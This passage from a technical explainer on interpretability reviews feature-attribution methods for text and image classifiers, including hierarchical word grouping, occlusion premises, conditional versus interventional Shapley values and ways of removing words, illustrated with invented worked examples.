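$$\phi(a,b) = \sum_{K} \frac{|K|!\,(M-|K|-2)!}{(M-1)!}\,\big[v(K \cup \{a,b\}) - v(K \cup \{a\}) - v(K \cup \{b\}) + v(K)\big]$$

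As before, $v$ is the model's output when only those parts of the text are present. To save computation, HEDGE uses only the nearest stretches on either side, and $M$ counts those together with $a$ and $b$.

Cutting "not a bad film" between "not" and "bad" would break an interaction of 0.70, while cutting before "film" would break an interaction of 0, so HEDGE cuts off "film" first and keeps "not a bad" together. Chen and colleagues report a positive review with the same phrase, which BERT classified correctly. In explaining BERT's prediction, HEDGE isolated "not a bad" at the first step. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, classified the same review as negative, and HEDGE's explanation showed that the LSTM had missed the link between "not" and "bad".

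HEDGE scores a stretch of text by running the model on that stretch alone and subtracting the probability of the most likely other class from that of the predicted class. "Not a bad" would get 0.75 - 0.25 = 0.50. This score is closer to a measure of whether the phrase is sufficient for the prediction than of whether the prediction depended on it.

Chen and colleagues also tried building the tree from the bottom up with the same interaction measure, but this worked less well. For the review "a waste of good performance", the bottom-up version joined "waste" and "good" only at the last step. They suggest that estimates of interaction are least accurate in the first merges, which involve many small pieces, and that the errors then accumulate.

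### The case against the adjacency rule

*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argues that grouping only neighbouring words can make an explanation unfaithful. Transformers compare all words with one another in parallel, so their design doesn't require them to combine neighbouring words first. Many tasks also require combining distant parts of the input.

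The main example comes from natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. One sentence describes a buffet as "available", and the other says somewhere "has a" buffet. The model correctly answered that the first implies the second. Without the adjacency rule, the explanation grouped "available" with "has a", and the two occurrences of "buffet" with each other. With the rule, these words could be connected only once the entire input had merged into one group, which explains nothing. The example is strong because the distance between those words depends partly on where one sentence ends and the other begins.

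Their algorithm is simple:

1. Start with every word as its own cluster.
2. Calculate the interaction between every pair of clusters, wherever they are in the text.
3. Merge the pair with the largest interaction.
4. Repeat until one cluster holds the whole text, which takes $n - 1$ merges for $n$ words.

They measure an interaction by how much removing one cluster changes the attribution score of the other:

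$$\phi_{ij} = \big|A(c_i) - A^{-c_j}(c_i)\big| + \big|A(c_j) - A^{-c_i}(c_j)\big|$$

Here $A(c_i)$ is the score of cluster $c_i$, and $A^{-c_j}(c_i)$ is its score after $c_j$ is removed. The paper's main text prints $c_i$ as the scored cluster in both terms, but the proof in its appendix is consistent with the version here. Any attribution method can supply $A$, and the paper uses leave-one-out and LIME.

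With leave-one-out, "not" scores 0.65 when "bad" is present and -0.05 when it is absent, a change of 0.70. "Bad" scores 0.30 with "not" and -0.40 without it, also a change of 0.70. The two changes add up to an interaction of 1.40, twice the value given by the formula for $I$. Every other pair has an interaction of 0, so the algorithm merges "not" and "bad" first and leaves "a" out.

Using absolute values matters when two phrases give redundant evidence. HEDGE keeps the sign and splits the text where the interaction is lowest, so it treats an interaction of -0.38 between "terrible" and "not good" as weaker than no interaction at all. It would readily separate the two phrases, although each strongly affects how much the other matters. Ju and colleagues treat them as connected because they use the absolute value.

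They tested the method on BERT classifiers for SST-2 and for MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for inference. The classifiers had accuracies of 91.7 and 83.9 percent. They measured AOPC, the average drop in probability, at cut-offs of 10 and 20 percent, and removed words both by deleting them and by replacing them with padding. The table averages the results in percentage points:

| Method | Groups it can form | SST-2 | MNLI | Both |
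|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACD | Neighbours only | 35.1 | 60.6 | 47.9 |
| Leave-one-out | None | 38.7 | 66.3 | 52.5 |
| HEDGE | Neighbours only | 39.8 | 69.6 | 54.7 |
| LIME | None | 41.5 | 71.0 | 56.2 |
| Ju and colleagues | Any | 50.1 | 75.4 | 62.8 |

The lead over HEDGE is about ten points on SST-2 but only about six on MNLI. This slightly weakens the argument, because distant words should matter most in inference. There may have been less room for improvement on MNLI, where every method already caused large drops. The methods in the table also differ in how they score words, so we cannot tell from the totals how much of the gap is due to the adjacency rule itself.

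Two control experiments are more informative. The first merged clusters at random. This slightly beat the ungrouped scores at some cut-offs on SST-2, probably because random groups in short sentences are sometimes meaningful by chance, but it brought no improvement on MNLI. The second used the same interaction score as the full method but merged only adjacent clusters. It did much better than random merging, and the full method, which can merge any clusters, did better still on both datasets at every cut-off.

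This grouping takes a lot of computation. The first round compares every pair of words, and each later round compares the new cluster with all the others, for a total of about $n^2$ interactions. Each interaction takes about three runs of the model, so a 20-word sentence needs roughly 1,200 runs and a 250-word review nearly 190,000. Storing earlier results halves these figures. Using LIME as the scoring method takes even more computation.

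Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PE*, try to reduce this computation by using the model's internal representations of words to help decide which words belong together. Their motivating example is the sentence "Even in moments of sorrow, certain memories can evoke happiness", in which "even" and "sorrow" belong together but are not adjacent. Their method built trees six times as fast as the LIME version of Ju and colleagues' algorithm and got higher AOPC scores. But for the AOPC test they ranked single words, mainly by leave-one-out effect, so those scores do not show that the groups in the tree are right.

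### Whether a removal test can settle the dispute

The evidence against the adjacency rule comes from AOPC, a test that can favour explanation methods that remove words the same way it does. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that AOPC with a single deleted word is the same as leave-one-out.

They demonstrated the problem on SST-2 with leave-one-out, HEDGE, and a method called Marg, which replaces a word with many alternatives that BERT considers plausible and averages the results. By changing only how the test altered the text, they could make any of the three come out best:

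| How the test alters the text | Leave-one-out | HEDGE | Marg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes important words | **0.541** | 0.466 | 0.477 |
| Replaces important words with BERT's suggestions | 0.378 | 0.324 | **0.391** |
| Pads unimportant words | 0.935 | **0.978** | 0.928 |

Higher is better in every row. The differences are often small, but each method wins on the test that most resembles it.

A year later, largely the same researchers used AOPC to argue against the adjacency rule. They defended their use of AOPC by testing with both deletion and padding, and by noting that they had not invented a new way of scoring words. The adjacent-only control is a better defence because both versions of the algorithm use the same scores and the same test, so a mismatch between scoring and testing cannot easily explain why one does better than the other.

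The unrestricted algorithm still has another advantage, because it can choose from many more groups and chooses them by the effects of removal. A test that removes words will tend to favor it for that reason. The result therefore shows that BERT's output depends on combinations of distant words in ways that groups of adjacent words don't capture, but not that BERT processes those distant words as a unit when the text is complete.

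This hardly matters for showing that distant interactions exist. We can calculate $I$ for two words at opposite ends of a text, and if it is large, a tree that only groups neighbours cannot show it until the group includes everything in between. It is much harder to test by removal whether an unrestricted tree gives a more accurate overall picture. A cleaner experiment would train a model on texts whose labels depend on a known pair of distant words, then check which method recovers the pair.

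### Building components from hidden states

Searching for interactions is expensive because it needs so many model runs. A cheaper idea is to read the groups off the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the network. Parola, Sabet Jahromi and colleagues, in *Explaining Transformers Through Similarity Difference and Uniqueness Masks*, tried this in a pilot study with BERT and the similar model RoBERTa. These models add a special classification token to the text and base their prediction on that token's final hidden state. The method compares every other token with it:

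1. For each token $i$, measure the angle $\theta_i$ between its final hidden state and that of the classification token.
2. Give every pair of tokens the similarity $D_{ij} = \exp(-|\theta_i - \theta_j|)$.
3. Choose a threshold $\epsilon$ and draw a link between two tokens if $D_{ij} \ge \epsilon$. Tokens that a chain of links connects form a component.
4. Make a mask that drops isolated tokens and keeps those in larger components. Repeat with other thresholds to get more masks.
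5. Run the model with each mask, either setting the embeddings of the dropped tokens to zero or blocking attention to them.

The last stage borrows its weights from SIDU, short for Similarity Difference and Uniqueness, an older method for images. If $P$ is the original prediction and $P_i$ is the prediction with mask $i$, the weight is

$$W_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert P - P_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\sum_{j}\lVert P_i - P_j\rVert$$

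The first factor is large when the prediction for the masked text is close to the original prediction, and $\sigma$ sets how close it must be. The sum is large when this prediction differs from the predictions for the other masks. The heatmap is a weighted average of the masks with the highest weights.

The component version failed to separate the tokens that people had marked as relevant from the rest. On film reviews with BERT, the marked tokens received an average score of 0.821 and the others 0.814. With RoBERTa, the unmarked tokens scored slightly higher, at 0.899 against 0.892. Results on Canadian refugee decisions were similar, and Parola and colleagues call the scores essentially random with respect to what people had marked.

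The premise is doubtful because two tokens at the same angle to the classification token need not resemble each other, just as two cities 1,000 kilometres from Paris need not be close together. If two hidden states lie 60 degrees from the classification token on opposite sides, they are 120 degrees apart, yet $D_{ij}$ has its maximum value of 1. In the hundreds of dimensions that BERT uses, two otherwise unrelated states that are both at 60 degrees would typically be about 76 degrees apart. A small difference in $\theta$ is therefore weak evidence that two tokens point in similar directions, although a large difference does prove that they point in different ones.

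Each token enters the calculation only through one angle, so finding the graph's components amounts to sorting the tokens by angle and splitting the list at wide gaps. At a threshold of 0.99, a gap must exceed about 0.6 degrees to separate two tokens. If 300 tokens were spread evenly over 40 degrees, the gaps would be about 0.13 degrees and all the tokens would form one component. The mask would then keep the whole text and reproduce the original prediction, which gives the first factor of $W_i$ its maximum value. This may be why relevant and irrelevant words all received high scores. The rule also drops isolated tokens, so it could discard the token most closely aligned with the classification token.

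A simpler version without components worked better. It kept the tokens closest in angle to the classification token and gradually added more. On film reviews with BERT, relevant tokens scored 0.735 on average and irrelevant ones 0.341. SHAP separated them more sharply, at 0.583 against 0.030. Parola and colleagues prefer the simpler version's longer highlighted passages because people also tend to mark whole phrases. All these figures measure agreement with people, so they don't show whether any of the heatmaps is faithful. Neither version scores components individually, since each mask mixes all the surviving components.

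### Separate regions in images

An object in a photograph can be visible in several separate pieces, for instance when a person walks in front of a bus. *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kroening and Sun, 2021) presents a method for such cases. It defines an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that still produces the network's original classification when the rest of the image is a plain background colour. These pixels do not have to be connected.

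Finding such a set exactly would take far too long, so the method first ranks pixels by responsibility, a measure from the theory of causation. The responsibility of a region is $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other regions that must be hidden, without changing the answer, before hiding this region as well changes it. Suppose either of two wheels is enough for the answer "bus". Hiding one wheel doesn't change the answer, so leave-one-out gives both wheels a score of zero. Once one wheel is hidden, hiding the other changes the answer, so $k = 1$ and each wheel has a responsibility of one half.

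The algorithm divides the image into four regions, tries every combination of hidden regions, and calculates each region's responsibility. It then divides each region that has some responsibility into four smaller ones and repeats these steps on them. It runs this process from 50 different starting divisions and averages the results, because a single division can cut an object in unhelpful places. Finally, it adds pixels in order of rank, wherever they lie, until the network gives its original answer. The search assumes that important pixels lie inside important regions. Chockler and colleagues say this held in their experiments, but it need not always hold.

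To test the method, they made a dataset called Photo Bombing by covering parts of the objects in ImageNet photographs and recording which pixels they had covered. They reasoned that a good explanation should avoid those pixels. More than 60 percent of their explanations included none of the covered pixels, almost 20 percentage points more than for RISE, the next best method.

This test has the same weakness as checking whether a heatmap falls inside a box around the object. If the network did use the covering, a faithful explanation should include it. Smaller explanations are also less likely to touch the covering by chance, and the paper's explanations were consistently smaller than those of the other tools. Size cannot fully explain the result, though, because the explanations from DeepCover, another tool in the comparison, were smaller than RISE's but overlapped the covering more.

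The advantage disappeared on ordinary photographs. Chockler and colleagues used pictures containing a red panda whose position was known, and counted how often each method's explanation matched that position well. DeepCover succeeded in 76.7 percent of cases, their own method in 72.3 percent and RISE in 55.8 percent. Choosing separate regions therefore seems most useful when the object appears in separate pieces.

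A set of pixels can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary for it. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) divides an image into sufficient and necessary parts. It also defines a "1-complete" explanation, a set of pixels that the network classifies with the same confidence as the whole image. Different networks had different patterns of sufficiency and necessity, so one set of regions cannot represent everything a network needs.

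### Passages and fields as units

Prompts for language models often divide naturally into parts, such as instructions, retrieved documents and the user's question. Researchers can choose these parts as the groups in advance instead of searching for groups.

*TabSHAP* (Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi, 2026) groups words by field to explain a language model that classifies table rows written as text, such as "age:50 workclass:private". It always removes a whole field, name and value together. Deleting only the "5" would leave an age of 0, and the change in the model's output would reveal little about how it used the person's age. TabSHAP tries many combinations of fields and compares the model's class probabilities with the original ones. A field's score is the average similarity to the original when the field is present minus the average when it is absent.

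On income and heart disease data, removing fields in TabSHAP's order reduced the model's confidence faster than removing them at random or in order of their importance to a conventional tree-based model. Chaudhary and colleagues shift the scores so that the lowest is zero, then rescale them to add up to one. The lowest-scoring field therefore gets zero even if the model relied on it. Chaudhary and colleagues also do not measure interactions between fields, so two fields that matter only together could still be hard to recognise.

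Repeated passages cause another problem. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, score instructions, retrieved passages and dialogue turns as units. Their method is also called RISE, but it has no connection to the image method. It asks how much information a unit $C_i$ gives about the model's output $T$ beyond what the other units already give:

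$$\Delta_i = I(C_i;\, T \mid \text{all other units})$$

Here $I$ is conditional mutual information, not the interaction above. The aim is to stop a passage from gaining credit just because it appears several times.

Sengupta and colleagues give the example of a person who asks the way to a café and hears the same correct directions from two people, one after the other. They say that the first speaker should get the credit and the second almost none. But they prove that two exact duplicates both score zero, since each adds nothing to the other. An auditor looking for the passage that caused an answer could therefore find none. Removing the copies together as one component would reveal their influence.

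In one test on GPT-2 with overlapping passages, the method got exactly the same average results as removing one unit at a time. In another example, removal assigned 92 percent of the importance to the question and almost none to the passages. Sengupta and colleagues treat this as a failure of removal. Their own method assigned the question approximately zero importance. Neither result is very helpful, since the model could hardly have answered without the question. Someone who wants to know which passage the model used should keep the question in place and compare only the passages.

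### Readability and freedom of grouping

The best argument for grouping only adjacent words is that people can read the groups. "Not a bad" is a phrase, but readers need the rest of the sentence to make sense of a group such as "beguiling … comedy", which Ju and colleagues found in a review of a Disney film. Their diagrams show only the newest group at each step, because a full tree of scattered words would be hard to draw.

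Experiments with people show that groups of adjacent words or regions can be useful. Singh and colleagues asked eleven graduate students to choose the more accurate of two models from explanations of their predictions. For ImageNet photographs, only ACD helped them do better than chance, although its lead over the other methods could have been luck. The students also said they trusted the models more with ACD. In a test of HEDGE, nine online workers guessed an LSTM's prediction from the phrase that each method scored highest. They were right 89 percent of the time with HEDGE, 82 percent with leave-one-out and 68 percent with ACD. But the researchers had to limit phrases to five words because some unbroken stretches were too long to be useful.

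Neither experiment compared adjacent groups with scattered ones, so any loss of readability from scattered groups is still a guess. The adjacency rule has a clearer drawback, since in the buffet example it hid the connection that best explained the answer. However, allowing scattered groups also creates a statistical problem. A 20-word sentence has 190 pairs of words but only 19 pairs of neighbours, and with ten times as many candidates, the largest interaction is more likely to be an artefact of how the model responds to broken sentences.

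For checking a model, it seems better to search without the adjacency rule and deal with readability afterwards. A display can highlight "not" and "bad" in the full sentence and give the drop in score from removing them together, 0.25, and their interaction, 0.70. Where a text has natural units, such as fields or passages, removing those first takes less computation and leaves the model with more normal input. A search for smaller groups can then focus on the units that matter.

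## What must hold for a removal to explain a prediction

People usually read an occlusion score as a fact about the model: the output fell when this word disappeared, so the model relied on the word. That inference needs four premises:

1. The removal takes away the word's information and adds none.
2. The model's output on the reduced input is meaningful.
3. The remaining inputs do not stand in for the removed one.
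4. The answer came from the input at all.

A word can get a high score without having mattered if removing it also adds something to the input, or if the model's output on the reduced input means little. A word the model used can score zero if another word provides the same information, or if the model had already learned the answer in training. The same is true of components, image regions and passages in a prompt.

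### Premise 1: the removal adds nothing

"Not a bad film" violates this premise, because deleting "not" leaves "a bad film", which has the opposite meaning. In the invented classifier, the probability of "positive" falls from 0.75 to 0.10. If the deletion had only removed evidence, we would expect a fall to about 0.50, the output with none of the three words. Lost evidence therefore accounts for 0.25 of the drop, and the other 0.40 comes from the negative claim that the deletion introduced.

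Replacing words instead of deleting them also adds content that can affect the prediction. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) gives the example of the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" and an explanation that marks "gorgeous" and "seductive". It keeps those two words and either deletes the rest or replaces them with words from other texts. The probability of "positive" falls from 0.78 to 0.72 with deletion and to 0.61 with replacement. The marked pair does better than random sets of the same size 92 percent of the time with deletion and 68 percent with replacement.

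Their experiments on seven language models show a much larger gap. For a small Llama model that judged whether one sentence implies another, the words with the most attention beat random words 86.4 percent of the time under deletion but 42.6 percent of the time under filling, which is worse than chance.

A defender of occlusion can reply that a score only compares two inputs. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, point out that asking how far an input is responsible for an output makes sense only once we specify what the input would have been instead. On this view, 0.65 is the right answer if we ask what would have happened had the reviewer left out "not", but not if we ask how much evidence "not" supplied.

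This reply works, but it makes a score incomplete without its comparison, which few heatmaps include. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist that would make studies report such choices. Trying two very different removals also helps. For a Qwen model on the same sentence-pair task, Basu and Chakraborty got 77.3 percent with deletion and 77.5 percent with filling, so the choice of removal can't explain that result.

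### Premise 2: the output on the reduced input is meaningful

Hooker and colleagues worried that an output might fall because the altered input is unlike the training data, not because it has lost information. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) consider this argument too weak. They say that, for a single trained model, replacing the features undoubtedly caused the prediction to change. A model trained on such altered inputs would be a different model.

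Their own argument starts from the premise that someone who hears that a word was "important" expects to learn how the model came to treat that word as evidence. The training data largely determine the output on familiar inputs, but much less so on unfamiliar ones. The output then depends more on the model's prior, meaning the tendencies that come from its design and training settings, and on the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples.

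In a thought experiment, BERT is trained to classify single words using a sentiment dictionary, and each word is then removed by replacing it with BERT's mask token. Every input then becomes the same lone mask token, which never appeared in the sentiment training. Suppose two training runs both give "dull" a 0.95 probability of being negative, but one gives the mask token 0.50 and the other 0.90. The score for "dull", which is the drop in probability when the word is removed, is 0.45 in the first run and 0.05 in the second, although both models learned the same thing about the word.

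Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information from what people expect. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness have the same problem.

If a deployed model never receives a lone mask token in use, its response to one is weak evidence of how it treats real text. An auditor might object that accidents of training are part of the model. Basu and Chakraborty argue similarly against a method that fine-tunes a model on altered inputs before testing its explanations. They reasonably argue that an auditor needs to know about the model as deployed, not about a version trained on altered inputs, but this doesn't make the scores more meaningful.

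Basu and Chakraborty's comparison with random words is more helpful. If deleting random words harms the prediction as much as deleting the marked ones, the harm is not evidence that the marked words were especially important. Under deletion, explanations did worse than random in 18 of 56 English tests. Basu and Chakraborty also tried removing steps from models' written reasoning. In one sentiment test with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the marked steps had a high comprehensiveness of 0.86 but beat only about 20 percent of random choices. The control is imperfect because some deletions make a text much odder than others of the same size.

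#### Training the model on reduced inputs

Hase and colleagues prefer to make reduced inputs familiar to the model during training. Their Counterfactual Training adds a second copy of every training example, with the same label but only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of its tokens. According to the supplement to their paper, this lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points on average over six datasets. Unlike ROAR, the method produces one model that can both do the task and be explained, but it can't be used to explain a model that is already in use.

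They also compared five ways of removing tokens. They trained BERT and RoBERTa with ten random seeds each on two datasets, SNLI (sentence pairs) and SST-2 (film reviews), then removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens at random. Every method removed the same share of tokens, so they took a larger fall in accuracy as a sign that the method produces less familiar inputs.

| Removal | What the model receives | Result without Counterfactual Training |
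|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | All tokens, but it cannot attend to the removed ones | One of the two best |
| Mask token | A mask token in each gap | One of the two best |
| Slice out | A shorter text | Up to 4.72 points worse than the attention mask (RoBERTa, SST-2) |
| Zero vector | A vector of zeros in each gap | Up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token (BERT, SST-2) |
| Marginalise | Several texts with plausible words in the gaps, whose predictions it averages | Often more than 10 points worse than the best |

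The last row probably makes marginalising look worse than it is. According to the supplement, the other methods used a majority vote over ten random removals per text, while marginalising used only one removal because it was so slow. A majority vote usually makes fewer mistakes than a single prediction.

Counterfactual Training mattered more than the choice of removal method. It improved accuracy on reduced inputs by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between the four methods tested with it.

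#### Searching for the best explanation

The same paper searches directly for the tokens that score best on sufficiency or comprehensiveness, to see how good an explanation can get. Its Parallel Local Search starts from ten random sets of tokens, repeatedly swaps tokens in and out of each set, and keeps a change only if the score improves. Most methods in the comparison, including LIME, were limited to about 1,000 runs of the model per explanation.

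Parallel Local Search was the only method that consistently beat random search, which simply tries random sets and keeps the best. LIME lost to random search on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. These are comprehensiveness scores, in percentage points, on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages:

| Method | Standard BERT | After Counterfactual Training |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 52.0 | 36.3 |
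| Random search | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| Parallel Local Search | 72.8 | 47.8 |

BERT is tiny by current standards, so the exact figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the drop between the columns is still instructive. Hase and colleagues say that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find sets of tokens that push the model's confidence to 0 or 1, so standard models only seem easier to explain. This probably accounts for part of the drop, but the table cannot separate it from a second effect. Counterfactual Training also teaches a model to predict from whatever words remain, which should lower comprehensiveness even if unfamiliarity played no part.

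*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* applies the same remedy from the start of training. Its model, Steerling-8B, learns by filling in masked tokens, so a masked position is a normal input for it. This makes premise 2 much safer for masking, but it doesn't help with redundant words or answers from memory. On average, Steerling-8B scored within about 10 percent of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

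### Realistic or independent replacements

Another option is to leave the model alone and replace removed features with values from real data, averaging over many of them. There are two ways to do this, and researchers have argued about them for years. Suppose we want to remove the weight of a person who is two metres tall. Conditional removal averages over the weights of people that tall. Interventional removal averages over everyone's weight, including 45 kilograms. If $K$ is the set of features that stay, $\bar K$ the removed ones, $x$ the input and $X$ a random example from the data, the two values are

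$$v_{\text{cond}}(K) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_K = x_K\big]$$

$$v_{\text{int}}(K) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_K, X_{\bar K})\big]$$

The two generally differ unless the features are independent of one another.

Janzing and colleagues defend interventional removal. They treat a model's inputs as the causes of its output. To find one input's effect, they argue, we should replace it with a value that doesn't depend on the other inputs, even if the features are related in the real world.

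Their example is a model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which ignores its second input. In the data, both inputs are always 0 or always 1, with equal probability. When both are 1, the values are:

| Removal | Neither kept | Only $x_1$ kept | Only $x_2$ kept | Both kept | Shapley value of $x_1$ | Shapley value of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Interventional | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

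Conditional removal gives $x_2$, which the model ignores, half the credit because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$. Janzing and colleagues consider this plainly wrong. Leave-one-out with conditional removal is arguably worse, since it gives both inputs zero credit because the removed input can always be inferred from the other.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues defend conditional removal in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020). They argue that interventional removal gives unreliable explanations because it splices unrelated examples together and relies on the model's output for the result. To show this, they generated data with 20 features, all noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the outliers, the first five readings showed the opposite value. A detector found every outlier, and the correct explanation was always those five features.

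Interventional Shapley values failed to rank the five features highest for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values made far fewer errors. The interventional method created new outliers by splicing readings near 0 with readings near 1, so it was partly explaining those.

Frye and colleagues' other main example is a network that predicts from census data whether someone earns over $50,000. They fine-tuned it to stop depending on the sex column. The new network made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5 percent of the data and had similar conditional scores, but its interventional score for sex was zero. They conclude that interventional scores can hide a model's dependence on a sensitive attribute.

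In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice between conditional and interventional removal depends on the question. They trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. Conditional removal gave credit to body mass index, which the model never received, while interventional removal gave it none.

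They then tested both on a model of loan defaults by setting each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average. Following the interventional rankings lowered the predicted risk much faster than following the conditional ones. But in a linear model, a feature's interventional Shapley value is the change in the prediction from setting that feature to its average, so this result was almost guaranteed. In a simulated search for the 40 genes out of 1,000 that determined a drug response, conditional rankings found more of the right genes.

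The two claims about sex in the census data are compatible.

The fine-tuned network no longer depends on the sex column, as the column's interventional score shows. It can still infer a person's sex from other columns, and the conditional score captures this. Finding out which inputs a model uses therefore requires interventional removal, while looking for proxies requires conditional removal. However, a conditional score alone can't prove that the model uses a proxy, because it also reflects harmless correlations.

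Counterfactual Training is closer to conditional removal. A model that learned perfectly from copies of texts with words removed would give each label the probability it has among texts with the same remaining words. Frye and colleagues show that conditional removal gives the same probability when the model is perfect.

Interventional removal is more common, partly because it is easier to compute. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of widely used tools such as TreeSHAP use it by default. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) keeps interventional removal but restricts it to realistic inputs. In tests on synthetic data, the restricted method's scores stayed closer to the correct interventional values even when the model behaved strangely on unrealistic inputs.

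Experiments with known answers have not settled the matter for text. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained small networks to perfect accuracy on artificial languages, so they knew which symbols had to interact. They tried several scoring methods with static, conditional and interventional replacements. Success varied greatly, and methods that did well on the artificial languages did not necessarily do well on English.

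### Premise 3: nothing stands in for the removed input

Suppose a review calls a film both "dull" and "boring", and an invented classifier gives these probabilities for "negative":

| Words present | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| both | 0.95 |
| either one alone | 0.94 |
| neither | 0.50 |

Leave-one-out gives each word a score of 0.95 - 0.94 = 0.01, which suggests that neither matters. Removing both lowers the model's output by 0.45. Each word's Shapley value is 0.225, the average of its effect when added first (0.44) and when added second (0.01). The two values add up to 0.45.

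These numbers are all correct. Leave-one-out shows that the classifier could do without either word, but joint removal shows that it needed at least one of them. The error is reading 0.01 as "the model did not use this word". Removing the synonyms together as a component avoids this error, but someone has to find them first. With three synonyms, removing any two still leaves the third, so even a search through all pairs would find almost no effect.

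Joint removal also cannot show how the classifier used the words. One network might add up the evidence from both, while another might rely on "dull" and use "boring" only when "dull" is absent. If the two networks give the same outputs for every combination of words, every removal method gives them the same scores.

Ranking such words is unreliable as well. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when features are strongly correlated and equally useful, no ranking can at once reflect each individual model, stay the same after retraining, and put every feature in order. Retraining with a new random seed can reverse the order of two interchangeable features half the time. They recommend averaging scores over at least 25 trained models and reporting ties. The average better reflects what such models tend to use, but an auditor usually has to explain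 one particular model.

### Premise 4: the answer came from the input

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that removal tests are unsuitable for large language models because these models may not need the text they are given. They may still predict a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word is removed, and they sometimes answer questions whose inputs lack the necessary information. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports the same problem with generated biographies. Removing the sentences that an explanation marked had a limited effect, whichever method chose them, because models could write plausible text from memory.

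Herrewijnen and colleagues also reply that if an explanation attributes the answer to certain words, and the answer stays the same without them, the test has exposed a bad explanation. An unchanged answer is therefore a valid result.

The reply is right about explanations that claim the answer depended on those words, but it goes too far if it means that the model ignored them. Memory can substitute for a passage just as "boring" can substitute for "dull", but editing the prompt cannot remove memory. A model asked when the Cassini probe was launched might get "1997" from the passage when it is there and from memory when it is not.

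Changing the passage is more informative than removing it. If we change the year in the passage from 1997 to 1996 and the model answers 1996, it must be using the passage. If it still answers 1997, it is relying on memory instead, at least when the two conflict. Removing the whole passage is also useful because it shows how much probability the model gives the answer without it.

Language models can also change their answers for reasons that have little to do with the missing content. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that deleting a comma can change the answer, that unnatural text can make a model refuse, and that the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. A removal experiment on such a model therefore needs repeated runs of both the original and the reduced prompt, with refusals counted separately from changed answers.

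## Ways to remove a word

A text classifier cannot run on a sentence with a hole in it. To remove a word, researchers have to give the model a different text or change how it reads the original, and either choice leaves traces. Take the review "It's a masterpiece." Counting "'s" and the full stop, it has five tokens, and there are at least seven ways to remove the fourth:

| Removal | What the model receives | What it leaves behind |
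|---|---|---|
| Deletion | It's a . | Broken grammar and a shorter text, with the full stop moved from position 5 to 4 |
| Padding token | It's a (filler) . | A visible gap, filled with a token that models normally skip |
| Unknown token | It's a (unreadable word) . | A gap that looks like a very rare word |
| Mask token | It's a (hidden word) . | A gap that BERT learned to fill by guessing |
| Zero embedding | It's a (zeros) . | A gap filled with numbers that belong to no word |
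| Blocked attention | It's a . | Broken grammar, with the full stop still at position 5 and nothing at 4 |
| Language model's suggestions | It's a classic. It's a failure. | Normal grammar and length, but new content |

Padding tokens make the texts in a batch the same length. Models normally block attention to these tokens, so they get little training in processing them. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the network. BERT adds a position code to each embedding, so the network can still detect a token at position 4 after the word's own numbers are set to zero.

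Deleting a word can break a text's grammar, which can badly distort the scores. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) describes a hypothetical classifier that labels every ungrammatical text negative. Deleting almost any word from a positive review would sharply lower its positive score, even if the word carried no sentiment. In a negative review, no deletion would change anything. The scores would reflect the classifier's grammar rule and show almost nothing about which words it treats as praise.

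### Averaging over likely replacements

Input marginalisation avoids broken sentences by filling the gap with many plausible words and averaging the results. Siwon Kim and colleagues introduced it for text in 2020. If we don't know which word is at position $i$, the probability of class $c$ is an average over the words that could be there, weighted by how likely each one is in that context:

$$f_c(x \setminus \{i\}) \approx \sum_{w} p(w \mid x \setminus \{i\})\, f_c(x_{i \to w})$$

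Here $x_{i \to w}$ is the text with word $w$ at position $i$, and a language model such as BERT supplies $p$. The formula applies the law of total probability and would be exact if the classifier and the language model both gave the true probabilities.

Suppose that only four words fit "It's a ___." and that the models give these invented values:

| Word | Likelihood in context | Probability of "positive" | Product |
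|---|---|---|---|
| masterpiece | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.098 |
| classic | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 |
| comedy | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.220 |
| failure | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

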